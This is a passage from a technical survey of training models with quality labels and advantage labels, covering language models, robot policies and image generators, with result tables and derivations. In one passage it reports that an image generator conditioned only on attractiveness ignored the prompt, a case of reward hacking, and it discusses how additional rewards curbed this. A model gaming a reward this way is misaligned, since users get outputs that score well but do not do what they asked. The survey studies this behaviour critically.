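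The floor has a drawback with pass/fail rewards. When all eight responses fail, GRPO makes no update, but CoRPO gives each failure an advantage of −r_min. The update then makes the sampled responses less likely, with no successful response to reinforce. This extra effect cancels on average over many groups, but it adds noise, and Decugis and colleagues' analysis of Adam suggests that it raises entropy. Higher entropy may help a policy that has become repetitive and harm one that is already too random.

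A floor also doesn't stop the ratchet, because the relative cut-off above it keeps moving. Stopping it requires a ceiling, a score above which all responses count as equal. Setting a ceiling requires knowing what score is good enough, or at least the score above which differences are mostly scorer error.

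## Generating text, images and motions conditioned on a quality level

Conditioning on a quality level lets a model train on all the data, including the growing share that a rising cut-off would filter out. The model learns by ordinary imitation, with each sample's level as an extra input, and is always given the top level when generating. A perfect learner would then sample from the reference policy's distribution over outputs that reach the top level. Training with a pass/fail reward for reaching that level approaches the same distribution as the KL penalty shrinks.

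Suppose 400 samples are split evenly into four quality levels. Filtering for the top level would train the model on only 100 samples, while conditioning on the level trains it on all 400. The model uses the other 300 to learn what the labels mean and what good and mediocre samples have in common, such as grammar or how to grasp an object.

The policy could instead take the raw score as input, and a user would request a very high score. In the earlier example, one of the eight responses scored 0.97 and none scored 0.99, so a model given a target of 0.99 would have to extrapolate from very little data. When 100 samples share a quality label, the model can separate what they have in common from the quirks of individual samples.

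### Tags and grades for text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) used two levels while training small language models from scratch. A tag before each sentence or line of code marked it as "good" if its score reached a threshold and "bad" if it didn't. When started from the good tag, the trained model wrote text with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

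Filtering, which dropped whole documents with a low average score, also removed much of the unwanted content. But on two of the three tasks, avoiding personal information and writing tidy code, it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method. Weighting samples by their reward brought little improvement. The tags had a slight advantage in the comparison with filtering because they marked single sentences or lines, and Korbak and colleagues found that tagging these short segments worked much better than tagging whole documents. Filtering also did at least as well as the tags on a set of programming problems.

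Tags worked best when they were used from the start of training. The personal-information score, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tags throughout training and 0.0018 with tags only in an additional stage after half of ordinary training. Even the tagged models produced more unwanted text as an automated adversary refined its prompts.

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model several grades at once, so that users could adjust its behaviour after training. In the method as *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, a separate model first learns to predict grades for attributes such as correctness and coherence. The language model then learns to write responses that match given grades, and it can generate training data for another round. The HelpSteer grades run from 0 to 4, and in use the model is given a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

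*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in this training makes the responses actually earn the requested grades. Its revised method samples several responses per prompt and moves the model towards the distribution that Bayes' rule gives:

P(response | grades) ∝ P(response) × P(grades | response).

A reward model estimates the last factor, the probability that a response deserves the grades.

Numbers may not be the best way to express a grade. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compared a SteerLM variant, which received numerical grades, with a model that received feedback in words. The SteerLM variant drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, while the model with worded feedback stayed close to its starting point. However, the variant was not trained in the same way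 as the original SteerLM, so the result is weak evidence about numerical grades in general. The same kind of training also works with labels other than quality. *Steerable by Design* (2026) conditions a language model on concepts, using signals extracted from each reply.

### Quark's loop

A model that trains on a fixed collection of text has few examples to learn from beyond the best text in it. In Quark, Lu and colleagues therefore let the model add its own samples. GPT-2 continues 85,000 prompts, many of which provoke toxic text, and a commercial classifier scores the results. After sorting the whole pool into its five levels, the method draws training samples from each level equally often and maximises

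log p(y | x, level k) − β × KL(original model ‖ new model),

where x is the prompt, y the continuation, and the KL divergence is summed over the tokens of y. This is the reversed KL divergence, which penalizes the new model for abandoning words that the original would often use. After some training, the model writes new continuations with the top level as input, these join the pool, and the loop starts again.

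The main test measured the highest toxicity among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. Quark reduced this score from 0.527 to 0.196, while PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, reduced it to 0.218. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark and to 14.3 with PPO.

Lu and colleagues then varied where the new samples came from and which levels the model trained on. The table gives toxicity and perplexity on validation prompts, and lower is better for both.

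| Source of new samples | Levels in training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model given the top level | All | 0.194 | 12.7 |
| Model given a random level | All | 0.286 | 12.4 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.5 |
| Model given the top level | Top only | 0.115 | 21.9 |
| Model without labels | Top only | 0.263 | 14.2 |

Most of the improvement depends on sampling from the top level, because this adds better text to the pool than GPT-2 usually produces. Training on the top level alone lowered toxicity further, but the text became much less natural and more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few samples it was trained on.

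The last two rows are hard to reconcile. When a model trains only on the top level, every sample has the same label, so leaving the label out should make little difference. Yet toxicity was 0.115 with the label and 0.263 without it. How much filtering hurts performance in this experiment may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

Using more levels lowered toxicity but slightly worsened the language. For an ideal learner, the KL divergence from conditioning on the top level rises from 1.6 nats with 5 levels to 2.3 with 10. The explicit KL penalty, at its default strength, mattered less than the number of levels. Removing it lowered toxicity from 0.194 to 0.192 and raised perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3. The model probably stays near its starting point mainly because it imitates samples from all levels.

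Because Quark sorts the text for all prompts together, a prompt that invites abuse may have no top-level continuation, like the hard prompt under the dataset-wide median. With conditioning, the model still trains on that prompt's continuations under lower labels, but it has to learn from other prompts what a top-level continuation looks like. This is easier for toxicity, which looks similar in many contexts, than it would be for the correctness of an answer.

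### The same loop for robot motions

*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to how well a robot moves. Its method, QCP, starts from successful demonstrations and scores each one on a simple measure, such as the number of steps it took or how smoothly the arm moved. It sorts the demonstrations into four equal-frequency levels and trains the policy to imitate them with the level as an input. The robot then attempts the task with the input set to the top level, and QCP adds the successful attempts to the dataset.

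Each new attempt is labeled with the level it reached, whatever level the robot received as input. Suppose eight demonstrations took 300, 280, 260, 240, 220, 200, 190 and 180 steps, and the top level contains the two fastest. If the robot then succeeds in 195, 185, 175 and 165 steps, the twelve runs form levels of three, and the top one contains 165, 175 and 180. The run of 190 steps drops to the second-best level, along with the new run of 195. If the labels weren't recomputed, the top level would still include runs of 190 steps, and conditioning on it would do less to make the robot faster.

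Recomputing the thresholds changes what every label means. A policy that had learned to associate the top label with runs of 180 to 190 steps would first have to unlearn this. Kang and colleagues therefore restart training each round, from random weights for small policies and from the original pretrained weights for a large one. Quark keeps training the same model while its levels change, and the model still improves, so restarting may be helpful but not essential.

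The policy followed the labels from the beginning. In Square, a simulated task, the first policy took 194 steps on average when asked for the top level and 308 when asked for the bottom one. All the new attempts in later rounds came from requests for the top level, but the four levels stayed in order in every round because the old demonstrations still provided examples of the lower levels.

Low-quality samples were useful only if they still showed how to do the task. When Kang and colleagues also added failed attempts as low-quality data, the policy got worse.

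### Selection and recombination

The robot might have improved only because more attempts produce more lucky ones. To test this, Kang and colleagues froze the first policy and collected 1,800 attempts while requesting the top level. They compared these with 1,800 attempts collected over six rounds, with relabelling and retraining between rounds. The target was smoothness, measured by how abruptly successive actions changed. They ran each version three times.

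With retraining, the median abruptness fell from 0.0324 to 0.0098. The frozen policy stayed at 0.0335, and even the smoothest of its 2,943 successful attempts had an abruptness of 0.0171, so more sampling alone did not shift the distribution.

Repeated selection doesn't easily explain the improvement either. If each new policy only reproduced the best quarter of its data, five updates could make a behaviour at most 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely. At least two of the frozen policy's 2,943 attempts should then have been as smooth as a typical final one, but none came close. The network must therefore have produced new movements. Kang and colleagues suggest that it combines parts of different runs. Because the label accompanies every short sequence of actions, the policy can learn a smooth approach from one demonstration and a smooth insertion from another.

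Giving each part of a run its own label worked badly, though that explanation might suggest doing so. In a single trial on Square, with arm speed as the target, success was 84 percent with one label per run and 48 percent with a label for each short segment. Segments were compared only with others from the same stage of the task, but their scores still partly reflected what the arm had to do at that moment. Moving fast while inserting a part can also make the attempt fail. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments on text, labels on single sentences worked better, probably because a reader can judge whether a sentence is toxic without seeing the whole document.

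### Conveyor belts and wine glasses

On a real conveyor belt, 20 cans arrived per minute, and the robot had to pick up as many as possible. A policy that imitated the 400 demonstrations without labels grasped 8.2 cans per minute, or 41 percent. After two rounds of new attempts, QCP grasped 13.0, or 65 percent. The arm's average speed rose from 189 to 258 millimetres per second, although the human operators had averaged 174.

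The policy trained only on the fastest 20 percent of successful runs started at 8.3 cans per minute and fell to 6.3. Its arm also moved faster than in plain imitation, but it missed more cans, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the loss of varied examples.

In another task, the robot carried wine glasses on a tray, and the labels measured how level the tray stayed. Human operators had succeeded in 50 of 382 attempts. QCP reduced the average tilt from 3.8 to 2.8 degrees and raised the success rate from 30.7 to 42.0 percent. Quality and success go together in this task because glasses are less likely to fall from a level tray. Conditioning on quality may help less when the two conflict.

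### Four levels or thirty-two

With more levels, conditioning on the top one means requesting higher quality, but fewer examples fall in that level. If scores are normally distributed, the average score in the top level is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean with 4 levels, 1.65 with 8, 1.97 with 16 and 2.25 with 32. With 400 demonstrations, the number of examples in the top level falls from 100 to 50, 25 and about 12.

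Kang and colleagues tested these four settings on Square with speed as the target, along with two policies that took a continuous score as input. The table shows results after six rounds. The last column combines success and speed, with each failed attempt counted as lasting the maximum 400 steps.

| Input to the policy | Success | Steps per success | Successes per 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
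| 4 levels | 70.3% | 139 | 3.2 |
| 8 levels | 63.2% | 120 | 2.8 |
| 16 levels | 57.7% | 116 | 2.4 |
| 32 levels | 28.1% | 112 | 0.9 |
| Continuous, 25th-percentile target | 55.0% | 246 | 1.7 |
| Continuous, 12.5th-percentile target | 67.0% | 209 | 2.5 |

Going from 4 levels to 8 saved 19 steps per successful run, but going from 8 to 32 saved only 8 more and reduced the number of successes by more than half. More levels also improved the target in Quark but made other results somewhat worse. This decline was smaller in Quark, perhaps because it has tens of thousands of samples in each level. The best number of levels therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as the noise in the scores.

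The comparison with continuous scores is less informative because the continuous targets came from the original demonstrations and stayed fixed, while the top level became more demanding in every round. A continuous policy whose target also moved might have become much faster. Kang and colleagues therefore present four levels with recomputed thresholds as a reliable default and do not rule out continuous scores.

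Conditioning also had mixed results against reinforcement learning with a speed bonus. In the main experiments on Square, QCP succeeded 82 percent of the time in 120 steps, while a method called EXPO succeeded 96 percent of the time in 163. EXPO did better by the measure in the last column, with 5.6 successes per 1,000 steps against 4.8. On a harder task with two arms, QCP was faster and succeeded twice as often, 22 percent of the time against 11.

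### Why requesting success can be too weak

When outcomes are partly random, a poor action sometimes earns a good label by luck. *Improving Reward-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Armed Bandits using Normalized Weight Functions* (Xu, Tajaddodianfar and Allison, 2024) studies this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown success rates. In an example with ten arms, choosing at random succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, and a policy conditioned on success reached only 13.1 percent.

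Conditioning on success scales each arm's probability only in proportion to its success rate. An arm that succeeds twice as often as another becomes twice as likely, even though the policy should always choose the better arm. Xu and colleagues therefore also use the policy conditioned on failure. They subtract its probabilities from those of the success policy, set negative results to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. In their example, this raised the success rate to 15.7 percent.

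Some algebra shows what the subtraction does. If the data contain arm a with probability π₀(a), the arm succeeds with probability p(a), and the average success rate is m, then

P(a | success) − P(a | failure) = π₀(a) (p(a) − m) / (m(1 − m)).

The term p(a) − m is the arm's advantage, so subtraction removes every arm that is worse than average and weights the others by their advantage.

The table shows the two methods applied to three arms that succeed 20, 15 and 5 percent of the time and appear equally often in the data. The last row shows guidance, which image generators use to amplify the label's effect.

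| Policy | 20% arm | 15% arm | 5% arm | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 13.3% |
| Conditioned on success | 50% | 38% | 13% | 16.3% |
| With failure subtracted | 80% | 20% | 0% | 19.0% |
| With guidance of strength 5 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 19.4% |

A loop also helps, because each round multiplies the probabilities by the success rates again. If each round used only the latest samples, the best arm would reach 81 percent after five rounds. The problem is smaller for text and recorded motions, because the score depends on the sample itself (for example, whether a sentence is toxic) rather than on luck.

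### Seven levels for every image

In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) train an image generator with seven labels per image. Seven reward models score 16 million images for properties such as attractiveness, agreement with the caption and scientific accuracy. For each reward, the researchers sort the scores into equal-frequency levels, which puts very different scales into a common form. They keep every image, and the generator receives all seven levels along with the caption.

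The generator starts from noise and repeatedly predicts in which direction to change the image. With guidance, it makes two predictions at each step, one for the top levels (v₊) and one for the bottom levels (v₋), and combines them:

v = (1 + ω) v₊ − ω v₋.

The strength ω controls how far the result moves away from what a poor image would look like. Dufour and colleagues show that this roughly corresponds to sampling images with probability proportional to

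P(image | top) × (P(top | image) / P(bottom | image))^ω.

With ω = 0, this is plain conditioning. A larger ω favors images that are much more likely to belong to the top levels than the bottom ones. Replacing top and bottom with success and failure gives the last row of the table of arms. The generators worked best with strengths of about 5 to 7, and higher values oversaturated the images.

The table below compares versions of the generator. GenEval tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested colours and positions, and ImageReward is one of the seven reward models.

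| Levels given to the generator | GenEval | Attractiveness | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 |
| Attractiveness only | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 |
| All seven | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 |
| All except attractiveness | 63 | 5.05 | 1.03 |

The generator conditioned only on attractiveness made the most attractive images but often ignored the prompt, a clear case of reward hacking. Rounding the score into levels did not prevent this. The six other rewards did much more to prevent it, because they penalize attractive images that don't match the prompt. GenEval is more trustworthy than the other two scores, because the generator trained on those.

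The placement of the thresholds mattered less than the choice of rewards. Equal-width levels matched equal-frequency ones at 57 on GenEval, and scored 6.32 for attractiveness and 0.98 on ImageReward. A version with finer levels at the top scored 6.40 for attractiveness but only 54 on GenEval. Adding the labels late worked fairly well. A generator trained for 450,000 steps without them and then 50,000 with them scored 56 on GenEval, although its ImageReward score was lower, at 0.88.

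Requesting a lower level of one quality can improve another. In a version trained partly on synthetic captions, Dufour and colleagues kept six requested levels at the maximum and lowered the one for attractiveness to 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on GenEval rose from 68 to 75, and the attractiveness score fell from 6.28 to 5.24. A user who cares more about accuracy than attractiveness can make this change without retraining the model.

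One possible reason is that few images reach the top level on all seven rewards. With four levels per reward and independent scores, only one image in 16,384 would do so, or about 1,000 of the 16 million. Such images are more common when the rewards are positively correlated and rarer when they are negatively correlated. Requesting the top level on all seven rewards can therefore bring back the problem of the extreme score, because the generator has very few examples to learn from.

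## Offline reinforcement learning with binary and graded advantage labels

A robot's logs mix good attempts with slow and failed ones, and the robot can rarely return to the same situation to try something else. Offline reinforcement learning usually handles this by training a value function to estimate how good each logged action was, then training a policy that favors the better actions. This second step, called policy extraction, can use the advantage as a real number or convert it into a discrete label.

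### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, compare the main kinds of policy extraction. Let the log contain actions aᵢ in situations sᵢ, with estimated advantages Aᵢ. A filter imitates only the actions above a threshold t, by maximising

Σ 1[Aᵢ > t] log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

The binary version of critic-regularized regression does this with t = 0. Top-10% imitation uses a simpler filter that keeps the 10% of episodes with the highest returns.

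Weighting keeps every action but gives better ones more influence:

Σ exp(Aᵢ/β) log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Conditioning also keeps every action, and gives the policy a label Lᵢ, which is 1 if Aᵢ > t and 0 otherwise:

Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, Lᵢ).

At inference, the policy always receives the label 1. Many robot policies generate actions from noise, much as image generators do, so their training uses a squared prediction error instead of the log probability.

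With unlimited data and a perfect network, filtering and conditioning would both produce the reference policy restricted to actions above the threshold. They differ only in whether the network learns from the rejected actions. Weighting would produce a different policy, the reference policy multiplied by exp(A/β), which is also the optimum under a KL penalty.

The effective sample size measures how much data a set of weights wᵢ really uses:

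(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

It equals the number of samples if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single sample dominates. The table shows it for the eight responses from the earlier example, whose average score is 0.554.

| Method | Effective sample size | Average score of the imitated policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate everything | 8 | 0.55 |
| Weights with β = 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.67 |
| Filter for positive advantage | 3 | 0.80 |
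| Weights with β = 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| Filter for scores above 0.8 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Weights with β = 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.92 |

In this example, weighting and filtering use about the same amount of data to reach the same average, even though weighting never drops a response. With β = 0.1, the best response gets 76 percent of the weight. Zhou and Levine cap the weights at 100 in their experiments, which limits how much one action can dominate. Conditioning on a positive advantage uses the same three positive examples as filtering, but the policy also learns from the other five responses.

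### Why a high return can be luck

Early methods of this kind conditioned on the return instead of the advantage. Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy that takes the reward remaining in the logged episode as an input, then sets that input to a high value when the policy is used. *RvS* (2021) uses the average reward over the remaining steps. It calculates this average using the maximum episode length, even when an episode ends early, so that stopping early doesn't inflate the average.

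Bayes' rule shows what such a policy learns. As *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it, requesting return R gives

P(a | s, R) = π₀(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s),

so the policy favors actions that often came before a return of exactly R. In a random environment, these need not be good actions.

Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. The log contains both equally often. Every episode with a return of 10 was a gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles and earns 2 on average, less than the 3.5 it would earn by choosing at random. Top-10% imitation also learns to always gamble, because the winning gambles are exactly the top tenth of the episodes. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning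 work for offline reinforcement learning?*, examine when methods that condition on the return are reliable.

Advantage labels avoid this if the advantage is averaged over possible outcomes. The expected return in this situation is 3.5, so the safe action has an advantage of 1.5 and the gamble has an advantage of −1.5. Every gamble then gets a negative label, including those that won.

Often, however, the advantage can only be estimated as the return of a single episode minus the expected return. A winning gamble then appears to have an advantage of 6.5. Rounding reduces the effect of this error, because a safe action with an advantage of 1.5 gets the same positive label. A policy conditioned on a positive label gambles one time in six and earns 4.5 on average. But if the threshold rises until only the top tenth of attempts pass, the policy goes back to always gambling, because a strict threshold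 on noisy advantages favors lucky outcomes.

### How RECAP labels robot actions

Amin and colleagues published their method, RECAP, in November 2025 along with π\*0.6, a model of about 5 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. At every stage of training, they collect data, train the value function, label every action, and train the policy with the labels as input.

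The value function is a smaller network that also sees the images and the instruction. Amin and colleagues scale its predictions by each task's maximum length so that they lie between −1 and 0, because tasks such as folding a shirt and assembling a box take different amounts of time.

RECAP estimates the advantage in two ways. During pre-training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, it subtracts the predicted value from the actual return of the rest of the episode. This needs only one prediction per action, but it leaves in all the luck of that episode. During fine-tuning on a particular task, RECAP looks only 50 steps ahead:

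advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + predicted value after them − predicted value now.

At 50 commands per second, this covers about one second. Chance events later in the episode no longer affect the label, but errors in the value function do.

The threshold differs between tasks and stages. During pre-training, about 30 percent of actions pass, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives the threshold as the 30th percentile of predicted values, which could suggest that 70 percent pass.

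| Data | Share with a positive label |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations in pre-training | About 30% |
| Demonstrations of the target task, before the robot practises | All |
| The robot's own attempts | About 40% |
| The robot's own attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts | About 10% |
| Human corrections during those attempts | All |

Amin and colleagues chose the strict 10 percent for T-shirts and shorts because demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy. An action has a positive advantage when it makes faster progress than predicted, so a higher threshold requires faster progress. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that an expert who takes over acts well.

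The label enters the model as text, just before the actions in the training sequence. Training omits the label from 30 percent of samples, so the same network also learns a policy that doesn't depend on it. After each round of practice, training restarts from the pre-trained policy and value function instead of the latest ones. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift.

### What RECAP improved

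Practice with RECAP more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached about 90 percent or more on every task except varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50 percent. Box assembly got slower after the first round but reached about twice its original rate after the second.

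Training on the labels could also remove a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues placed a shirt so that the starting policy often folded it with the collar facing down, and they counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues also compared exponential weighting and PPO with conditioning, using the same data. Weighting reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. PPO was stable only when each update could change the policy very little, and then it didn't improve much. Neither did clearly better than the policy from before the robot practised.

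The weighted and PPO policies started from a version of the model that had never been trained on advantage labels, while RECAP's policy had also been trained on them throughout pre-training. Some of RECAP's lead may come from that earlier training, so the comparison is weaker evidence for binary labels than it looks.

### Moving the threshold or strengthening guidance

RECAP builds on CFGRL, a method from Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. They consider policies of the form

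π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) f(A(s, a)),

where f is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. Any such policy is at least as good as the reference policy. For a single decision, the reason is simple. The average advantage under the reference policy is zero by definition, and f moves probability from actions with lower advantages to actions with higher ones, so the new average can't be negative. A pass/fail label is the special case in which f is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

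CFGRL reaches such a policy with the kind of guidance that Dufour and colleagues used for images, but it amplifies the difference between the prediction with the positive label (v₊) and the one without any label (v). At each step from noise to a finished action, the policy moves along

v + w (v₊ − v).

A strength of w = 1 is plain conditioning. In general, a strength of w roughly corresponds to a policy proportional to

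π₀(a | s) × P(positive | s, a)^w.

Frans and colleagues found that a larger w improved results, although they note that w should make no difference if the label depended only on an exact advantage. P(positive | s, a) would then be 0 or 1, and raising either number to a power doesn't change it. One likely reason w matters is that estimated advantages are noisy, so similar actions sometimes get positive labels and sometimes negative ones. Another is that the early denoising steps start from almost pure noise, which could still become a good or a bad action.

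With guidance, a designer can adjust w after training, whereas a new threshold requires new labels and a new training run. Amin and colleagues still prefer to raise the threshold. They found that strong guidance pushed actions to the edge of what the policy had learned and made the robot's movements too aggressive. Guidance also has no effect on the part of their model that plans the next subtask in text. When they use guidance, they keep w between 1.5 and 2.5.

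The two controls also differ in how much they amplify errors. If an exact label marks the top 10 percent of actions as positive, conditioning on it makes no action more than ten times as likely. Guidance has no such limit when labels are noisy. Suppose a flaw in the value function gives one action in 1,000 a positive label every time, while all the others get one 40 percent of the time. The mislabeled action then makes up 0.25 percent of the policy's choices at w = 1, 1 percent at w = 2.5, and 90 percent at w = 10.

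### Weights and labels from the same advantages

*STEAM* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a towel-folding robot to compare weighting with conditioning, keeping the advantages, data and starting model the same. Plain imitation succeeded in 33.3 percent of attempts, exponential weighting in 73.3 percent, and conditioning on binary labels with guidance in 92.3 percent.

Liu and colleagues attribute the 19-point gap to the range of their advantages, which lie between −1 and 1. They argue that exponential weights then differ too little, so the many frames in which the robot stalls or moves backwards still influence the policy. But the range of the weights also depends on β. With β = 1, the best frame counts 7.4 times as much as the worst, and with β = 0.2 it counts about 22,000 times as much. They report only one weighted policy, so a smaller β might have closed some of the gap.

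The binary policy, unlike the weighted one, also used guidance with a strength of 2.5. The reported percentages are consistent with as few as 15 attempts for weighting and 13 for conditioning, and with so few attempts the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The gain over plain imitation is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

Another experiment from the same paper shows the value of measuring advantage finely before rounding it to a binary label. To estimate advantages, Liu and colleagues train a network on pairs of frames from expert demonstrations to predict the time between them by choosing among a number of bins. If a robot covers in 32 frames what would take an expert 50, its attempt gets a high advantage. The policy receives only a binary label in every case, but the number of bins greatly affected its success rate.

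| Bins in the advantage network | Success at folding towels | Successes per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 27.3% | 41 |
| 8 | 54.6% | 51 |
| 32 | 92.3% | 58 |

With two bins, the network can distinguish only forward movement from backward movement. Almost all forward movement then gets a similar advantage, and the threshold can't separate fast progress from slow.

The source of the labels mattered more than how the policy used them. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on labels from a value function like RECAP's, again with guidance. These policies succeeded 49.6 percent of the time on average across four tasks, compared with 83.5 percent for policies that used the frame-pair advantages.

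Labels can also hurt performance when the data varies little in quality. In a simple task of moving objects between two plates, Liu and colleagues had 50 demonstrations, almost all of them good. Because the threshold was a quantile, 20 percent of the frames still didn't get the positive label, and the policy did slightly worse than plain imitation, which succeeded 63.8 percent of the time. After they added 594 of the robot's own attempts, which varied much more in quality, the policy trained with labels succeeded 80 percent of the time.

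### Two, three and four levels

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot learns more from finer labels. One robot stacked three bowls and another hung a key on a hook. Each policy trained on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately made mistakes and recovered from them.

A network labels each moment by comparing the current camera images with those from 50 frames earlier. With two levels, the label is positive if the robot seems to have progressed by more than 30 frames' worth of normal work. With three levels, the positive label is the same, but the negative one is split into "no clear progress" and "moving backwards". The table shows successes in 30 attempts for policies that received the label either as text or directly in every layer of the network that generates actions.

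| How the label enters | Levels | Bowls | Key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 2 | 21 | 12 |
| Text | 3 | 20 | 6 |
| Text | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Inside the action network | 2 | 27 | 17 |
| Inside the action network | 3 | 26 | 10 |

Finer labels never helped in these tests. For the bowls, the results differ by only one attempt. For the key, the differences are larger, but the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. With the label inside the action network, for example, the interval is 39 to 73 percent for two levels and 19 to 51 percent for three.

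The three-level version couldn't have shown much benefit, because it doesn't divide the good actions. The top level covers the same actions as it does with two levels, so a perfect learner conditioned on it would behave identically. The extra level may even have made the top level harder to distinguish, because the action network receives the three labels as the numbers 1, 0.8 and 0, which puts "no clear progress" much closer to "good" than to "backwards". Wang and colleagues say they did not test labels that grade quality on a calibrated scale.

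Moving the binary label from the text into the action network also raised success, from 70 to 90 percent for the bowls and from 40 to 57 percent for the key. When the label is part of a long instruction, changing it may have little effect on the robot's movements.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a network should predict the label directly, as theirs does, instead of computing a fine score and rounding it. Subtracting a value function's estimates at two moments combines their errors, and the threshold then turns small errors into wrong labels. On held-out recordings of the bowl task, their network identified 79 percent of the good frames, compared with 71 percent for a RECAP-style value function with a threshold. About 98 percent of the frames that each method marked as good were in fact good.

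But the two methods also mark different shares of the data as good. Wang and colleagues' version of the RECAP rule labels the top 70 percent of frames positive, whereas Amin and colleagues used 30 or 40 percent. The direct network labels about 95 percent of the training frames positive. The recordings contain only short mistakes, so a rule that marks 30 percent of frames as bad will reject many good ones, no matter how accurate its score is. The gain may therefore come as much from a more suitable threshold as from skipping the fine score.

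A test on a third robot opening a wardrobe door compared filtering with conditioning over 50 attempts each. A policy that imitated all the data succeeded 34 percent of the time. Removing the 5.7 percent of frames with a negative label raised this to 76 percent, and keeping those frames but conditioning on the label raised it to 86 percent. Most of the improvement came from identifying a few bad frames. The further 10-point gain from conditioning is only about 1.3 standard errors, though the conditioned policy was also faster, at 43 seconds per success against 51. Filtering does little harm when it removes so few frames, whereas the filtered policy on Kang and colleagues' conveyor belt lost 80 percent of the successful runs from its training data.

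### The case for continuous advantages

Zhou and Levine report the best results so far for an unrounded label. They first give two reasons why giving the policy a real-valued advantage directly tends to work poorly.

One is that the policy tries to match the requested number. Suppose the label y is the true advantage A plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Requesting y, with guidance of strength w, gives a policy proportional to

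π₀(a | s) exp(−w (y − A)² / 2σ²).

If a policy is conditioned on a numeric advantage and given a target of 1, it is no more likely to choose an action with an advantage of 2 than one with an advantage of 0. Raising the target helps only until it exceeds every advantage in the training data. A binary label avoids this problem because the actions labeled "above the threshold" include the best ones.

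The other reason is that the policy may ignore the requested advantage. A log usually contains one action per situation, so the data rarely shows how a better action differs from a worse one. On 20 simulated tasks, raising the requested advantage from low to high changed the policy's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. It made no real difference to success.

Their method, Advantage Guidance, solves the matching problem by subtracting two predictions, one for a request of 1 and one for a request of −1. The squares in the exponent then cancel:

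(A + 1)² − (A − 1)² = 4A.

The policy becomes proportional to π₀(a | s) exp(A/β) with β = σ²/(2w), which always favors a higher advantage.

To make the policy respond to the label, Zhou and Levine sample seven actions from an imitation policy in every logged situation, then use the value function to score these and the logged action. They normalise each of the eight advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, as GRPO does with a group of responses. A second network then learns only how the label should change the imitation policy's action. In their tests, normalising within each situation worked better than normalising over a batch or the whole dataset.

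The table shows average success in percent over ten training runs. The first four groups of tasks use logs of a robot pursuing random goals, and the last three use near-expert demonstrations. All methods share the same value functions.

| Tasks | Filter | Weights | Binary label with guidance | Continuous label | Advantage Guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cube | 75.7 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 91.8 | 94.9 |
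| Two cubes | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Scene | 89.9 | 84.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 | 86.0 |
| Puzzle | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 79.3 |
| One block | 75.1 | 61.6 | 77.9 | 73.5 | 95.9 |
| Two blocks | 55.4 | 35.4 | 76.5 | 61.8 | 91.4 |
| Chamber | 48.7 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 46.3 | 73.3 |

Advantage Guidance performs best in every group except Scene, where the binary label does best. Zhou and Levine attribute CFGRL's weaker results to its binary label, which discards information about how good an action is. The results for the plain continuous label suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. The continuous label beats the binary label in three groups and loses in four, including all three with near-expert demonstrations, although it was used without guidance.

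The extra sampled actions probably matter more. In the puzzle tasks, Advantage Guidance succeeded 79 percent of the time, while the other four methods in the table, which learned only from logged actions, succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. Three further methods that used no labels, but used the value function to score actions outside the log, reached 46 to 64 percent. The experiments don't include a fair test of rounding, which would give a binary policy the same sampled actions, second network and subtraction of a negative request.

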